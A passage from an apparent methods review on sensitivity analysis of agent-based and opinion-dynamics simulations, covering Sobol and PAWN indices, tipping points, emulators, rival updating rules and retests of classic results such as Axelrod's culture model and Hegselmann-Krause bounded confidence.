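Some models need fewer repeated runs of each setting. One team compared three methods of sensitivity analysis on a simulation in which agents roam a grid, harvest a renewable resource, reproduce and die. They ran the default setting 10,000 times and found that the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean had largely settled after a few hundred runs. Across 1,000 random settings, however, differences between repeats made up less than 1 per cent of the total variance. They could therefore run each setting only once when estimating Sobol indices, with almost no loss of accuracy, and use the saved runs to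 test more settings. A modeller can check whether this holds for another model, with little computation, by repeating a small sample of settings before the full analysis.

### Averages that describe no run

Repeating the runs makes the estimate of an average more precise, but this does not help if the average is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose half the runs at some setting end in consensus and the other half end with two equal camps at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 1. The variance of opinions is 0 under consensus and 0.25 with two camps, so the average variance over many runs is 0.125. That looks like moderate disagreement, although no run ended that way.

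A better output here is the share of runs that end in each state. *An Exploration of Drivers of Opinion Dynamics*, by Weinans, Steinmann and colleagues, uses this output for a model of 100 agents, each with an opinion and a more slowly changing value, both between −1 and 1. Agents break links with neighbours whose opinions are far from their own, form links with like-minded agents, and move their values towards those of their neighbours. To update its opinion, an agent tries a random new one and keeps it if it brings the agent closer to neighbours with similar values or further from neighbours with very different values. Agents sometimes keep an opinion that fits worse, at a rate set by an input called temperature.

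Weinans and colleagues sorted the final states into consensus, polarisation into separate groups, and coexistence, where many opinions remain without forming clusters. They ran 10,000 settings ten times each and applied PAWN to the share of runs that ended in each state. These are the indices for six of the ten inputs:

| Input | Consensus | Coexistence | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
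| Maximum number of neighbours | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Opinion updates per step | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Opinion distance at which links can break | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Value distance at which agents repel | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Chance of changing a link | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Temperature was the most important input for all three outcomes, but the indices do not show the direction of its effect. Weinans and colleagues therefore varied these six inputs one at a time, with 100 runs at each value. At low temperatures, most runs ended in polarisation. Consensus was most likely at a temperature of about 0.5, and at higher temperatures coexistence became the most common outcome. The team suggests that a moderate amount of randomness helps agents leave their bubbles and reconnect with the rest of the network.

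Consensus was also more likely when agents updated their opinions often, rarely changed their links, broke links only with very dissimilar neighbours, and ignored differences in values. About half the runs still polarised when the team effectively switched off repulsion. But most runs converged when the network was fixed, so in this model much of the division comes from agents being free to change neighbours.

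Using shares of runs as the output does not remove the noise. If a setting has a 50 per cent chance of consensus, about one in nine batches of ten runs will have two or fewer runs, or eight or more, that reach consensus.

Averaging can also hide the direction of an effect, as Borgonovo and colleagues found with the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of how organisations make decisions. Decision makers, problems, solutions and "choice opportunities" (occasions for making a decision) move around a grid, and decisions happen when they meet. Many decisions solve nothing because no problem is present or the problem has moved away. The output was the share of decisions that solved a problem, which averaged 10.3 per cent.

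The team used the model to try out a six-step protocol in which the modeller chooses the output, the goal of the analysis, the parts of the model to vary, the method, the values to try, and how to display the results.

Borgonovo and colleagues used the same runs to rank the inputs and to check whether conclusions ever reversed. They ran all 11,664 combinations of ten inputs, three of which switched between different rules for access to decisions, 100 times each. They then compared every pair of combinations that differed in a single input, and tested whether the difference in output was larger than noise would explain.

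The number of choice opportunities ranked second in importance. Raising it from 25 to 40 increased the share of decisions that solved a problem on average, but reduced it in 26.5 per cent of the pairs. The increase always helped in organisations where important problems had access to more choice opportunities than minor ones, but it helped in only 47 per cent of the pairs where all problems had equal access. The best combination had few choice opportunities, so a manager who added more because of the average effect would have moved away from it.

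The evidence was much stronger for the claim that a hierarchy among problems reduces the share. None of the 5,832 pairs showed a statistically significant exception. As with the Volterra principle, the ranking of inputs didn't show which claim was reliable, since the inputs behind the two claims ranked first and second.

### Which output, and at what time?

Weinans and colleagues knew in advance which outcomes they wanted to count. A modeller who does not can find typical outcomes with SSRCA (simulate, summarise, reduce, cluster and analyse), the clustering method that Rohr and Nardini applied to their tumour simulations. They described each of 54,450 runs by hourly counts of four kinds of cell over ten days, and judged the model sensitive to an input if that input's values differed significantly between most pairs of clusters.

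Four of the ten inputs passed this test. The same four had the highest total-effect indices in a separate Sobol analysis, at 0.77, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.07, and the other six had indices of at most 0.03. The agreement is encouraging, but SSRCA only labels inputs as sensitive or insensitive, so it does not distinguish the input with an index of 0.77 from the one with 0.07. In this test it also varied only two inputs at a time and kept the other eight at their default values, so it could not have found an interaction among three inputs.

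The result also depended on how Rohr and Nardini summarised the model's output. When they described each tumour by the final arrangement of its living cells instead of by cell counts, they found a fifth sensitive input, the minimum rate at which cells migrate. This makes sense because movement affects where cells are more directly than how many there are. Anyone analysing an opinion model faces the same choice, for example between counting the agents on each side of an issue and recording their positions in the network.

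In Mengesha and colleagues' simulation, a parameter's importance could depend heavily on which output was analysed. The preference for partners with similar incomes had a total-effect index of 0.29 for inequality but 0.03 for recent wealth. The normalisation of payoffs dominated every output, with total-effect indices of 0.77 for inequality and 0.98 for recent wealth, although it looks more like an auxiliary assumption than a core one in a paper about rationality and attitudes to risk. Its effect on wealth is to be expected, because rescaling payoffs rescales what agents earn. But rescaling alone cannot explain its effect on inequality, which was measured by the Gini coefficient, because the coefficient does not change if everybody's wealth is multiplied by the same number. Normalisation must therefore be altering how agents play or how they fare relative to one another.

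The results of a sensitivity analysis also depend on when the modeller reads the output. In Tomašev and colleagues' model of personal assistants, people recover more slowly from a sudden shock if the assistant has more influence. The table shows how much remains of the slowest-closing part of the gap between people's values and the best values.

| Steps after the shock | Influence 0.1 | Influence 0.5 |
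|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 93% |
| 120 | 7% | 39% |
| 600 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The assistant's influence makes a modest difference at step 10, a large one at step 120, and almost none at step 600. An analyst who checked the output only at the end of a very long run would conclude that the influence was unimportant, although it had delayed the recovery by hundreds of steps.

The usual remedy is to calculate the indices at many points in time and plot them as curves. If only the long-run state matters, the modeller has to check that the model has reached it. In initial runs of the harvesting simulation with 1,000 random settings, the population changed strongly during the first few hundred steps and then mostly fluctuated around a steady level. The study therefore used the average from step 500 to step 1,000. This smoothed out the oscillations, but the study deliberately left out a slower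 process, the evolution of traits that agents inherit from their parents.

### Tipping points

In the harvesting simulation, 11 of the 15 inputs had a tipping point at which the whole population died out. The team found these by varying one input at a time over a wide range, which took 1,650 runs. One of these inputs was the rate at which the resource spreads between neighbouring squares. When it spread faster, the population swung more widely. At some rates the swings reached zero in some runs but not in others, and at still higher rates the population always died out.

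The Sobol analysis of the same model took 17,000 runs and showed none of this. It identified the energy cost of harvesting as influential, but a sensitivity index does not show whether an input kills the population or only reduces the number of survivors. A few extreme settings also had a disproportionate effect. In a sample of 1,000 settings, the 61 with the largest populations accounted for half of the variance. With the range first chosen for the starting population, almost 90 per cent of the runs ended in extinction, so the team narrowed the range to leave enough surviving populations to analyse.

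They recommended varying one input at a time first and adding a global method afterwards. The two methods suit different purposes, though Saltelli and colleagues criticised one-at-a-time tests. Varying a single input shows where the model tips, but it would have missed the very large populations in this simulation, which appeared only when several inputs changed together. Using both methods shows the shape of the response to each input and the interactions between inputs, and takes a tenth more runs than the Sobol analysis alone.

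In the opinion model of Weinans and colleagues, the global analysis gave the chance of changing a link a sensitivity index of just 0.01 for consensus, among the lowest of the ten inputs. Yet varying that chance on its own had a large effect. Consensus was the most likely outcome at very low values, and most runs polarised above 0.025. If the global analysis covered the full permitted range, from 0 to 1, only about one setting in forty fell below 0.025, so the tipping point hardly affected the index. Part of the difference may also arise because the global analysis varied the other inputs, while the second analysis kept them at their defaults. Real friendships and followings may well change slowly enough to fall in this low range, where the input matters most.

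One remedy is to divide the inputs into regions and analyse each separately. Beer, Kuehn and Piazzola (2026), in *The Role of Bifurcations in Parameter Estimation*, did so with a model of plants in a dry landscape, which is simple enough to solve on paper. With rainfall a and plant mortality m, vegetation can persist only if a is at least 2m, and its stable level is then

[a + √(a² − 4m²)] / (2m)

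If plant mortality (m) is 0.45, reducing rainfall from 1.00 to 0.91 lowers the vegetation from 1.60 to 1.16. Reducing it slightly further, to 0.89, removes the vegetation altogether. Above the threshold, desert is also a stable state, so the outcome depends partly on the initial amount of vegetation. Beer and colleagues defined four regions of inputs and starting conditions around the threshold, and designed their analysis to track the Sobol indices over time in each. In three of the regions, all runs approach the same kind of state. In the fourth, small differences in mortality determine whether a run ends in vegetation or desert.

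They knew where to draw the regions because they had a formula. With an agent-based model, the modeller first has to find the tipping points by experiment, which is another reason to begin with simple curves. Fitting a model to data can also be difficult. Where two stable states were possible in the study, the data could not reliably identify rainfall and mortality together, and observations from before the system settled were important for estimating them at all.

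### Replacing the simulation with something faster

Many of these remedies need more runs than is practical with a slow model. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest varying inputs in groups or running only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. They also suggest using an emulator, as Ciampaglia did for the model of Wikipedia-style communities, if tests show that it reproduces the original model accurately.

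The harvesting simulation failed such a test. The team fitted a regression formula to the results from 1,000 settings, hoping to explain at least 90 per cent of the variance. A formula with a straight-line effect for each input explained less than half. Adding curved effects and interactions among up to three inputs produced a formula with 606 coefficients that still explained only 70 per cent. A smooth formula could not capture a population that drops to zero at a tipping point and occasionally becomes enormous.

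Sensitivity indices calculated from an emulator describe the emulator and may not match the simulation. Suppose the emulator explains 70 per cent of the variance in the simulation's output and attributes half of that to one input. The input then accounts for about 35 per cent of the output variance, plus an unknown part of the 30 per cent that the emulator missed. Running more settings through the emulator makes the indices more precise but doesn't reduce this error. The modeller has to compare the emulator with simulation runs that were not used to build it, especially runs near any tipping point.

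A formula derived from theory can stand in for a simulation in much the same way. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, studies how AI-generated text spreads between collections of training data and the AI models trained on them, and treats it as an infection that passes between two populations. Whether the contamination persists depends on

R₀ = √( β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] )

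D stands for data and M for models. The β terms are the rates at which data and models become contaminated, the γ terms are the rates at which people clean the data or retrain the models, and the μ terms are the rates at which old data and models drop out of use. Contamination dies out if R₀ is below 1 and persists if it is above 1.

Wang calculated Sobol indices for R₀. Data cleaning, which requires detecting synthetic text, had the highest total-effect index (0.324), followed by data contamination (0.280), retraining (0.277) and model contamination (0.204). Wang describes detection as the intervention with the most leverage, but notes that the ranking follows from the formula and the assumed ranges.

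The formula treats data and models alike. Exchanging β_D and β_M leaves R₀ unchanged, so the gap between 0.280 and 0.204 can come only from their ranges, which were 0.10 to 0.70 for data and 0.15 to 0.70 for models. Detection outranks retraining for the same reason. Its range was 0.02 to 0.25, while the range for retraining was 0.02 to 0.20, and the ranges of the μ terms also differed slightly. If Wang had swapped the ranges for data and models, retraining would have ranked first.

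Wang also built an agent-based version, with 100 data collections and 50 AI models in a network, but did not use it to calculate the indices. When most collections and models were linked to each other, the equations behind the formula explained about 97 per cent of the variation in contamination over time. When a fifth of the AI models carried ten times as much traffic as the rest, this fell to 29 per cent. The formula for R₀ does not include the concentration of traffic, so the analysis could not give it an index, however much it may matter in the simulation.

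## How can the updating rule itself be tested?

A sensitivity analysis can calculate sensitivity indices only for what the modeller has made an input. In most opinion models, the updating rule is a fixed equation that takes those inputs, so it gets no index. Varying the parameters shows how the model can behave under that equation, but doesn't test whether the equation is right.

In the model of personal assistants by Tomašev and colleagues, for example, the assistant always pulls the person towards its picture of them. Changing α makes the pull stronger or weaker, but no positive value makes the person ignore or react against an assistant whose picture of them is no longer accurate. The paper also gives a more general formula, in which the pull can depend on how likely the person is to use the assistant, but the simulated rule omits this dependence.

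### One assistant, three rules

To see how much the rule could matter, keep the earlier values of w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and v = 0.002, with an environment that moves in a constant direction. Once the person moves at the same speed as the environment, the assistant trails the person by v/λ = 0.02. This gap depends only on how the assistant learns, so it is the same however the person responds to the assistant. Now consider three possible responses:

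- **Assimilation:** the person moves towards the assistant's picture at any distance, as in the original model.
- **Bounded confidence:** the person ignores the assistant when its picture is more than 0.01 away.
- **Repulsion:** the person moves away from the picture when it is more than 0.01 away, and towards it when it is closer.

The two alternative rules, the bound of 0.01 and the results below are an illustration and do not come from Tomašev and colleagues.

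In each step the environment moves the person forward by wL, where L is the tracking lag. The assistant subtracts αv/λ under assimilation, adds nothing under bounded confidence, and adds αv/λ under repulsion. The total has to equal v, which gives

assimilation: wL − αv/λ = v, so L = 0.04(1 + α/λ)

bounded confidence: wL = v, so L = 0.04

repulsion: wL + αv/λ = v, so L = 0.04(1 − α/λ)

| Rule | Lag with α = 0.02 | Lag with α = 0.08 |
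|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| Bounded confidence | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Repulsion | 0.032 | 0.008 |

A population that starts with no gaps reaches these values. At first the assistant is within the bound and attracts the person under all three rules. But attraction alone would let the gap grow to 0.02, so the gap passes 0.01, and from then on the rules differ.

A more influential assistant therefore makes people fall further behind, makes no difference, or helps them keep up, depending on the rule. Fitting the model to data may not reveal that it uses the wrong rule. Suppose repulsion is the true rule and researchers observe a lag of 0.032 with α = 0.02. If they assume assimilation, they can match this lag exactly by setting w to 0.075 instead of 0.05. The fitted model predicts that raising α to 0.08 would increase the lag to 0.048, but the lag would actually fall to 0.008.

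The rules give different lags only because the bound is smaller than the gap. With a bound of 0.03, the person would never get far enough from the assistant to ignore or resist it, and all three rules would give the same lag. A bound of 0.01 is tiny on a scale from −1 to 1. But if the environment moved ten times as fast, the gap would be 0.2, and the rules would differ for any bound below that.

The simplest way to test a rule is to replace one assumption and keep the rest, as in this example. Philosophers would call this structural robustness analysis. *Process interactions can change process ranking in a coupled complex system* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2014 hydrology study by Van Hoey and colleagues that varied the components of a model one at a time, and compares this to varying one parameter at a time. Both methods can miss interactions, for example if a new rule makes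 a difference only in a certain kind of network.

### Rebuilding a result in another program

A more demanding test is to reproduce a result in a program that other people built for another purpose. Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues did this in *Aligning Simulation Models* (1996) with Robert Axelrod's model of culture, in which each agent on a square grid has several cultural attributes, such as language or dress, and sometimes copies one from a neighbour. Copying is more likely when two neighbours share more attributes, and neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. The run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

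The other program was Sugarscape, an artificial world in which agents move around, eat, trade and fight. The team switched off movement, put an agent on every square, and replaced Sugarscape's rule for cultural change with Axelrod's. They then compared the number of separate cultural regions the two programs produced in 12 settings. In 11, the difference was not statistically significant. But on a 20 by 20 grid, Axelrod's program averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape averaged 9.23.

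They traced the mismatch to the order in which agents acted, a difference they had thought too small to remove. Sugarscape let every agent act once before any acted again, while Axelrod's program picked an agent at random each time, so some acted several times before others had a turn. When the team changed Sugarscape to match, the significant difference disappeared. Two months after the main programming work, they had also discovered that Sugarscape changed the neighbour's culture where Axelrod's program changed the active agent's, which matters because agents at the edge of the grid have fewer neighbours.

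Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards of agreement between models, from strongest to weakest: identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable results, and the same relationships. Before the correction, Sugarscape met the weakest standard for the result Axelrod cared about most, which is that the number of regions first rises and then falls as the grid grows. The team also warn that models pass the usual statistical tests more easily when samples are small, because a test with few runs is more likely to miss a real difference. Nine of their 12 comparisons used only ten runs from each program.

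The team copied Axelrod's rule into Sugarscape, so their comparison tested the code and the auxiliary assumptions but not the rule itself. But once two programs agree, a modeller can change one thing and know what caused any new difference. When the team let 100 agents move around, the average number of cultures fell from about 21 to 1.1. They also point out that lasting diversity in Axelrod's model requires the chance of influence between completely different agents to be exactly zero. With any chance above zero, the population eventually ends up with one culture. A test has to change this feature of the rule to show that the result depends on it.

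The comparison and the extra experiments took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours combined, not counting the writing. That is a modest amount of time for learning what a published result depends on, though Axelrod's model was unusually simple and he was available to answer questions.

### Several rules in one equation

Modellers can also write a general equation that produces different updating rules depending on its parameter settings. Flache and colleagues called for more work comparing and integrating rival models of social influence. *Individual attitude change and societal dynamics* (Lorenz, Neumann and Schröder, 2021) later used a general equation of this kind to compare what several psychological theories of persuasion imply for a whole population.

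Attitudes in the model run from −B to B. As *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (2024) sets out the equation, an agent with attitude x who hears another agent's attitude m changes by the following amount (some of the letters are different here, to avoid clashes with earlier formulas):

c · s · (1 − x²/B²) · [dᵏ / (dᵏ + |m − x|ᵏ)] · (m − ρx)

Here c is how easily the agent changes and s is the credibility of the source. The first bracket slows change near the ends of the scale. The second discounts distant messages, giving half weight to a message at distance d, and k sets how sharply the weight falls with distance. At a distance of 2d, the weight is one fifth if k is 2 but about one in a million if k is 20. At that value the rule is practically bounded confidence with a limit of d.

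The last bracket contains ρ, which *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) calls the degree of assimilation. If ρ is 1, the bracket is m − x and the agent moves towards the message. If ρ is 0, the bracket is just m, so any favourable message makes the agent more favourable, a process Lorenz and colleagues call contagion. Suppose an agent at +2 hears from an agent at +1. With ρ = 1 it becomes more moderate, but with ρ = 0 it becomes more extreme, because the message is favourable.

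In their simulations, assimilation and contagion both produced consensus, but the consensus under contagion was radical. Motivated cognition, in which people discount messages that conflict with their views, produced polarisation or fragmentation. Source credibility had comparatively little effect on the distribution of attitudes. Since everything else in the program stays the same, these differences must come from the mechanisms. It would be hard to establish this by comparing separately published models.

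A general equation also turns the choice of rule into a choice of parameter values, so a modeller can calculate ordinary Sobol indices for ρ, d and k and look for the values at which the outcome changes. However, it covers only the rules built into it. The discount for distant messages can approach zero but never becomes negative, so an agent at −2 who hears a message of +2 either moves towards it or hardly moves. No setting makes the agent move further away because the message is too distant. A modeller can therefore use the equation to show that polarisation is possible without repulsion, but not to test what repulsion would add.

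### The rule as an input

When no single equation covers all the rules, the modeller can give each rule a label and draw the label at random, like any other input. One column of the tables in Saltelli's sampling scheme then contains labels instead of numbers. Sobol's formulas still work because they use only the average and variance of the output for each value of an input, so the values need no order.

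Baroni and Tarantola (2014), in *A General Probabilistic Framework for uncertainty and global sensitivity analysis*, compared five sources of uncertainty in a model of water in soil: the model's structure, the weather data, the crop parameters, the soil properties and the measurements of soil moisture. The most important sources differed between outputs. The structural choice was how to divide the soil into layers or cells. This is more like choosing a grid size than choosing between theories of influence, but the method is the same for both.

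We can calculate the indices by hand for the three rules in the assistant example. If the rules are equally likely and α is 0.02 or 0.08 with equal probability, the six lags in the table above have a mean of 0.04 and a variance of 0.000363.

1. The average lag is 0.06 under assimilation, 0.04 under bounded confidence and 0.02 under repulsion. The variance of these three averages is 0.000267, so the rule's first-order index is 0.000267/0.000363, or about 0.74.
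2. The average lag over the three rules is 0.04 when α is 0.02 and also 0.04 when α is 0.08. The first-order index of α is therefore 0.
3. The interaction between the rule and α accounts for the remaining 0.26.

The assistant's influence has no average effect because the rules disagree about its direction, but its total-effect index is 0.26.

Analysing each rule separately and averaging the results would not give these figures. The parameter α explains all of the variance under assimilation and under repulsion, and there is no variance under bounded confidence. The earlier paper by Yang and colleagues explains why the two approaches differ in general. The total variance is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means, and analysing one model at a time omits the variance between means, which here is 74 per cent of the total.

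In 2017, Heng Dai and colleagues introduced a process sensitivity index, which groups the rival equations for each process with their parameters. It measures how much variance would disappear, on average, if we knew both the right equation and its parameter values. In the example, the rule and α together make up one process, the assistant's influence. If w is also uncertain, and equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.08, the index is 0.62 for the assistant's influence and 0.31 for learning from the environment, and the remaining 0.07 comes from their interaction. A researcher can use the index to decide which process to study first, but it doesn't separate the effect of an equation from that of its parameters.

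These indices need many runs. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Quasi‐Monte Carlo Method for Concurrent Estimation*, reduced the number to N(p + 2) for each combination of equations, where p is the number of processes and N the number of parameter samples. Three processes with two equations each give eight combinations, so N = 1,000 requires 8 × 1,000 × 5 = 40,000 runs. An agent-based model that takes a minute per run would need about four weeks on a single processor, even without repeats to reduce noise from random seeds. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simple groundwater model and acknowledged that nobody had yet applied the indices to a complex system with many dimensions.

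### Inputs that exist only under some rules

Rival rules often have different parameters. The bound of 0.01, for instance, applies under bounded confidence and repulsion but not under assimilation. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in MAELIA, a farming simulation.

Simulated farmers in MAELIA normally decide what to do each day using rules that the modellers obtained from experts. A farmer might sow only between certain dates and when the soil is dry enough. Varying the numbers in these rules explores farmers' possible actions inefficiently, because many different settings lead to the same actions and some actions never occur. The team therefore added a farmer who follows a fixed list of dated operations. The outputs were identical when this farmer replayed the recorded actions of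 a rule-following farmer.

They described each list with 14 variables. Two of these, the number of times the farmer tills the soil and the number of fertiliser applications, determine which of the others exist. A third dose of fertiliser has a size and a date only if there are three applications. Pianet and colleagues argue that an ordinary Sobol analysis makes no sense here, because it would need a made-up size for a dose that nobody applied. This seems too strong for the simplest cases. If the program ignores the made-up value, the indices are still well defined, although they will be small for inputs that are seldom used. Dates that must follow one another are a greater difficulty, because they make the inputs depend on each other.

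Their own method measures how strongly each output depends on each decision, and treats decisions that do not apply as absent. They ran 5,000 lists for winter wheat on one plot, each over ten years of weather. The sizes of the fertiliser doses mattered most for yield, nitrogen lost from the soil and soil carbon. The choice of how many times to fertilise accounted for 17.6 per cent of yield's dependence on the decisions, about as much as the size of the first dose (19.0 per cent).

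The third dose accounted for only 8.7 per cent, but just a quarter of the lists had one. Correcting for how often each dose was used made the third dose the most important of the three and the first the least. The correction divides each dose's share by the square of the proportion of lists that include it, which multiplies the third dose's share by 16 and the first dose's by less than 2. This division accounts for most of the reversal. Pianet and colleagues justify it by saying that comparing two lists is informative about a dose only if both include it. But their measure also treats a list with the dose as very different from one without it, so comparing such pairs gives some information about the dose too.

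The study measures the importance of farmers' actions and bypasses the rules that produce them. That works for farming because the output, such as the yield, is separate from the actions. In an opinion model, the agents' opinion changes are the output, so replacing the rule with a fixed list of changes would leave nothing to explain. Modellers of social influence could instead adopt the study's treatment of inputs that exist only under some rules.

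### Who decides the weights?

The main objection to giving the choice of rule a sensitivity index is that it requires deciding how likely each rule is. Even equal weights assume that repulsion is as plausible as assimilation, and there may be no evidence for that. The table shows how the indices in the assistant example change with the weights.

| Weights on assimilation, bounded confidence and repulsion | Rule | α | Interaction |
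|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.74 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.5 and 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1, 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the ordinary analysis, in which the modeller varies only the parameters. Keeping the rule fixed amounts to giving it a weight of 1, so this analysis does not avoid the problem of choosing weights.

The groundwater study had the same problem. With equal weights, the total-effect index was 0.78 for snowmelt, 0.21 for geology and 0.15 for the rate at which rain refills the aquifer. Yang and colleagues then tried 2,000 random sets of weights. Snowmelt generally remained the most influential process, but geology tended to drop from second to last. They recommend basing the weights on all available information, including expert judgement.

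Better weights would not help if the right rule is missing from the list. The third row of the table shows that when repulsion is left out, α appears to have a consistent effect, because the results that would show otherwise are missing. As the 2025 paper states, the indices cannot detect an important process that the modellers left out, although a large mismatch with data may reveal that something is wrong.

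A modeller can avoid the weights by reporting the results for each rule separately. Yang and colleagues' earlier paper cites a 2019 study by Bianchi Janetti and colleagues that did this for three models of an aquifer's geology and found that the choice of model affected which parameters mattered. In the assistant example, the modeller would report that a more influential assistant increases the lag under assimilation, does not change it under bounded confidence with a bound below 0.02, and reduces it under repulsion with the same bound. These statements don't depend on how likely the rules are, and they remain true if somebody later proposes a fourth rule, although all the indices would then have to be recalculated.

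## Which results about human opinion survived changed assumptions?

Researchers have retested several well-known results about human opinion by changing an assumption and running the model again. In all five cases described here, the claim as people had understood it held up only in part, usually as a narrower claim that applies under certain conditions.

### Cultural diversity and small random changes

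Robert Axelrod built his model of culture, which Axtell's team reproduced in Sugarscape, to explain why people do not all end up the same even though they become more alike when they interact. In his 1997 account, copying between neighbours leaves the grid permanently divided into regions that have nothing in common and so cannot influence each other.

Physicists found that different cultures persist in simulations only if each cultural attribute has many possible traits. In *Global culture*, Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues (2003) put the threshold at about 50 traits for 2,500 agents with ten attributes. With fewer traits, one culture takes over most of the grid.

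They then tested the assumption that nobody ever changes a trait spontaneously, which Axelrod had suggested relaxing. They let the model run until it froze, gave one randomly chosen agent a random trait, let the model freeze again, and repeated this many times. The largest region typically grew with each cycle until the whole population shared one culture. A random change can give two neighbours from different regions a trait in common, which restarts the copying between them. Once everybody is identical, a random change either dies out or spreads to everybody, so the population becomes uniform again.

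In a further test, random changes occurred while the copying was still going on, with probability r in each step (one step is one meeting between two neighbours). In a uniform population of N agents, a single change takes about N ln N steps to die out or take over. If the next change usually arrives later than that, the population stays uniform. If changes arrive faster, they accumulate and diversity returns. The dividing line is roughly

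rN ln N = 1

If r is one in a million, a change arrives about once every million steps. A grid of 2,500 agents takes about 20,000 steps to absorb a change, so it has a single culture nearly all the time. A population of a million takes about 14 million steps, during which about 14 more changes arrive, so it stays diverse.

Axelrod's conclusion therefore survives in large populations, but his explanation has less support. Klemm and colleagues also ran a version in which agents copied their neighbours however little they had in common, and the size of the largest region depended on noise and population size in the same way as before. By Lehtinen's second rule, this should make us less confident that the preference for similar neighbours is needed for the result. In the noisy model, diversity lasts because new traits appear faster than copying removes them, and the regions keep changing instead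 of freezing.

The original result depends on r being exactly zero. Lowering r toward zero does not restore it, because even very rare changes eventually break up the frozen regions of a small population.

### A consensus that breaks down when tolerance rises

In the 2002 analysis of the Hegselmann-Krause model, raising the confidence limit ε seemed to move a population smoothly from many separate opinions to two camps and then to consensus. Hegselmann reported in 2023 that he and Krause had "completely overlooked" a crucial feature of their model, which is that the transitions are chaotic. A population that reaches consensus at one value of ε can split at a higher one.

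In a small example of how this can happen, seven agents start at 0, and one each at 0.1, 0.55 and 1. The table gives their positions in that order, with the seven identical agents listed once.

| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.100, 0.550, 1 | 0, 0.100, 0.550, 1 |
| 1 | 0.013, 0.072, 0.550, 0.775 | 0.072, 0.072, 0.165, 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.020, 0.079, 0.466, 0.663 | 0.083, 0.083, 0.083, 0.775 |
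| 3 | 0.076, 0.076, 0.135, 0.564 | No further change |
| 4 | 0.131, 0.131, 0.131, 0.131 | No further change |

The agent at 0.55 is the only link between the highest agent and the rest. When ε is 0.5, this middle agent is too far from the seven agents at 0 to respond to them, so it stays in the middle for a round and draws the highest agent down. By the time the middle agent joins the large group, the highest agent is close enough to follow. When ε is 0.6, the middle agent responds to the seven immediately and drops to 0.165. The highest agent is then 0.61 from its nearest neighbour, just beyond the 0.6 limit, and never moves again, but consensus returns when ε is raised to 0.7.

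The 2002 analysis used 625 agents and averaged 50 runs at each value of ε, with a new random population every time. Breakdowns like this one happen at different values of ε in different populations, so averaging would smooth them out.

Hegselmann's new method keeps the starting population fixed and finds every value of ε at which the run changes. The researcher runs the model once and records the smallest distance that occurs between two agents who are ignoring each other. Raising ε to any value below that distance gives the same run. At that distance the run changes, so the researcher uses it as the next ε and repeats the process. *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* includes an example with agents at 0, 0.18, 0.36, 0.68 and 1. The run changes at ε = 3/8 and next at 29/75, or about 0.387. A researcher who tried only 0.38 and 0.385 would see two identical runs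 and might wrongly conclude that the model was insensitive to ε.

The same paper proves that the list of such values is always finite, as Hegselmann had conjectured. It also proves that shifting or stretching the opinion scale does not change the results in any important way, as long as ε is stretched by the same factor. For example, a limit of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 gives the same groups as a limit of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100.

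The progression from many opinions to consensus as tolerance increases can still hold on average over many random populations, but a particular group will not necessarily agree more if its members become more tolerant.

### Do filter bubbles polarize people?

Keijzer and Mäs (2022) show in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* that whether personalised feeds drive people apart in a model depends on the rule agents use to update their opinions. Many politicians and commentators have argued that these feeds do so by showing people mostly views like their own, a claim the paper calls the personalization-polarization hypothesis.

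The hypothesis that feeds increase polarization by keeping opponents apart holds in reinforcement models, where contact between like-minded people makes them more extreme. In one version, people exchange arguments. Suppose two people each know three arguments against a policy and one for it. The argument in favour is the same for both, as are two of the arguments against. After talking, both know four arguments against and one in favour, so the favourable share has fallen from 25 to 20 per cent. Meeting a supporter of the policy would have taught them arguments in favour, so a feed that prevents such meetings increases polarization.

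In rejection models, which use repulsive influence, personalization reduces polarization because a filter bubble keeps opponents from meeting and pushing each other further apart. The most extreme agents mainly meet slightly more moderate ones, who gradually pull them back towards the centre.

Keijzer and Mäs illustrate the two predictions with typical runs of each model, with and without personalisation. These runs show that the effect can go in either direction, but not how large it is or how often it occurs.

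They also simulated bounded confidence, treating a low confidence limit as a feed that hides dissimilar views. They ran the model 100 times at each of nine settings, with 120 agents averaging ten network links each. Stricter filtering left the population in more separate groups, especially when agents' contacts also knew one another, but it did not push the groups further apart or make anyone more extreme. The effect of filter bubbles therefore differed across all three rules.

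Even if people repel each other, more exposure to like-minded people might not reduce polarization. In a talk listed in the German Physical Society's 2023 tutorial programme, *Stochastic Processes of Opinion Formation*, Mäs and three colleagues reported that such exposure sometimes increased polarization in models that combine attraction and repulsion. The simple prediction that it reduces polarization considers only which pairs of agents meet, not how each meeting changes later ones.

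The claim that survived is that personalization can increase polarization if contact with like-minded people makes users more extreme. The experiments that Keijzer and Mäs review have conflicting results on whether real users respond that way.

### Does it matter who acts first, or most often?

Modellers usually treat the order in which agents act as a technical detail. The 2002 analysis of bounded confidence briefly reported that its results did not depend crucially on all agents updating at once. One team later tested four update schedules in a model by Sylvie Huet and colleagues, in which 1,000 agents hold opinions on two issues. Two agents attract each other if they are close on both issues, ignore each other if they are far apart on both, and may move apart if they are close on one and far apart on the other.

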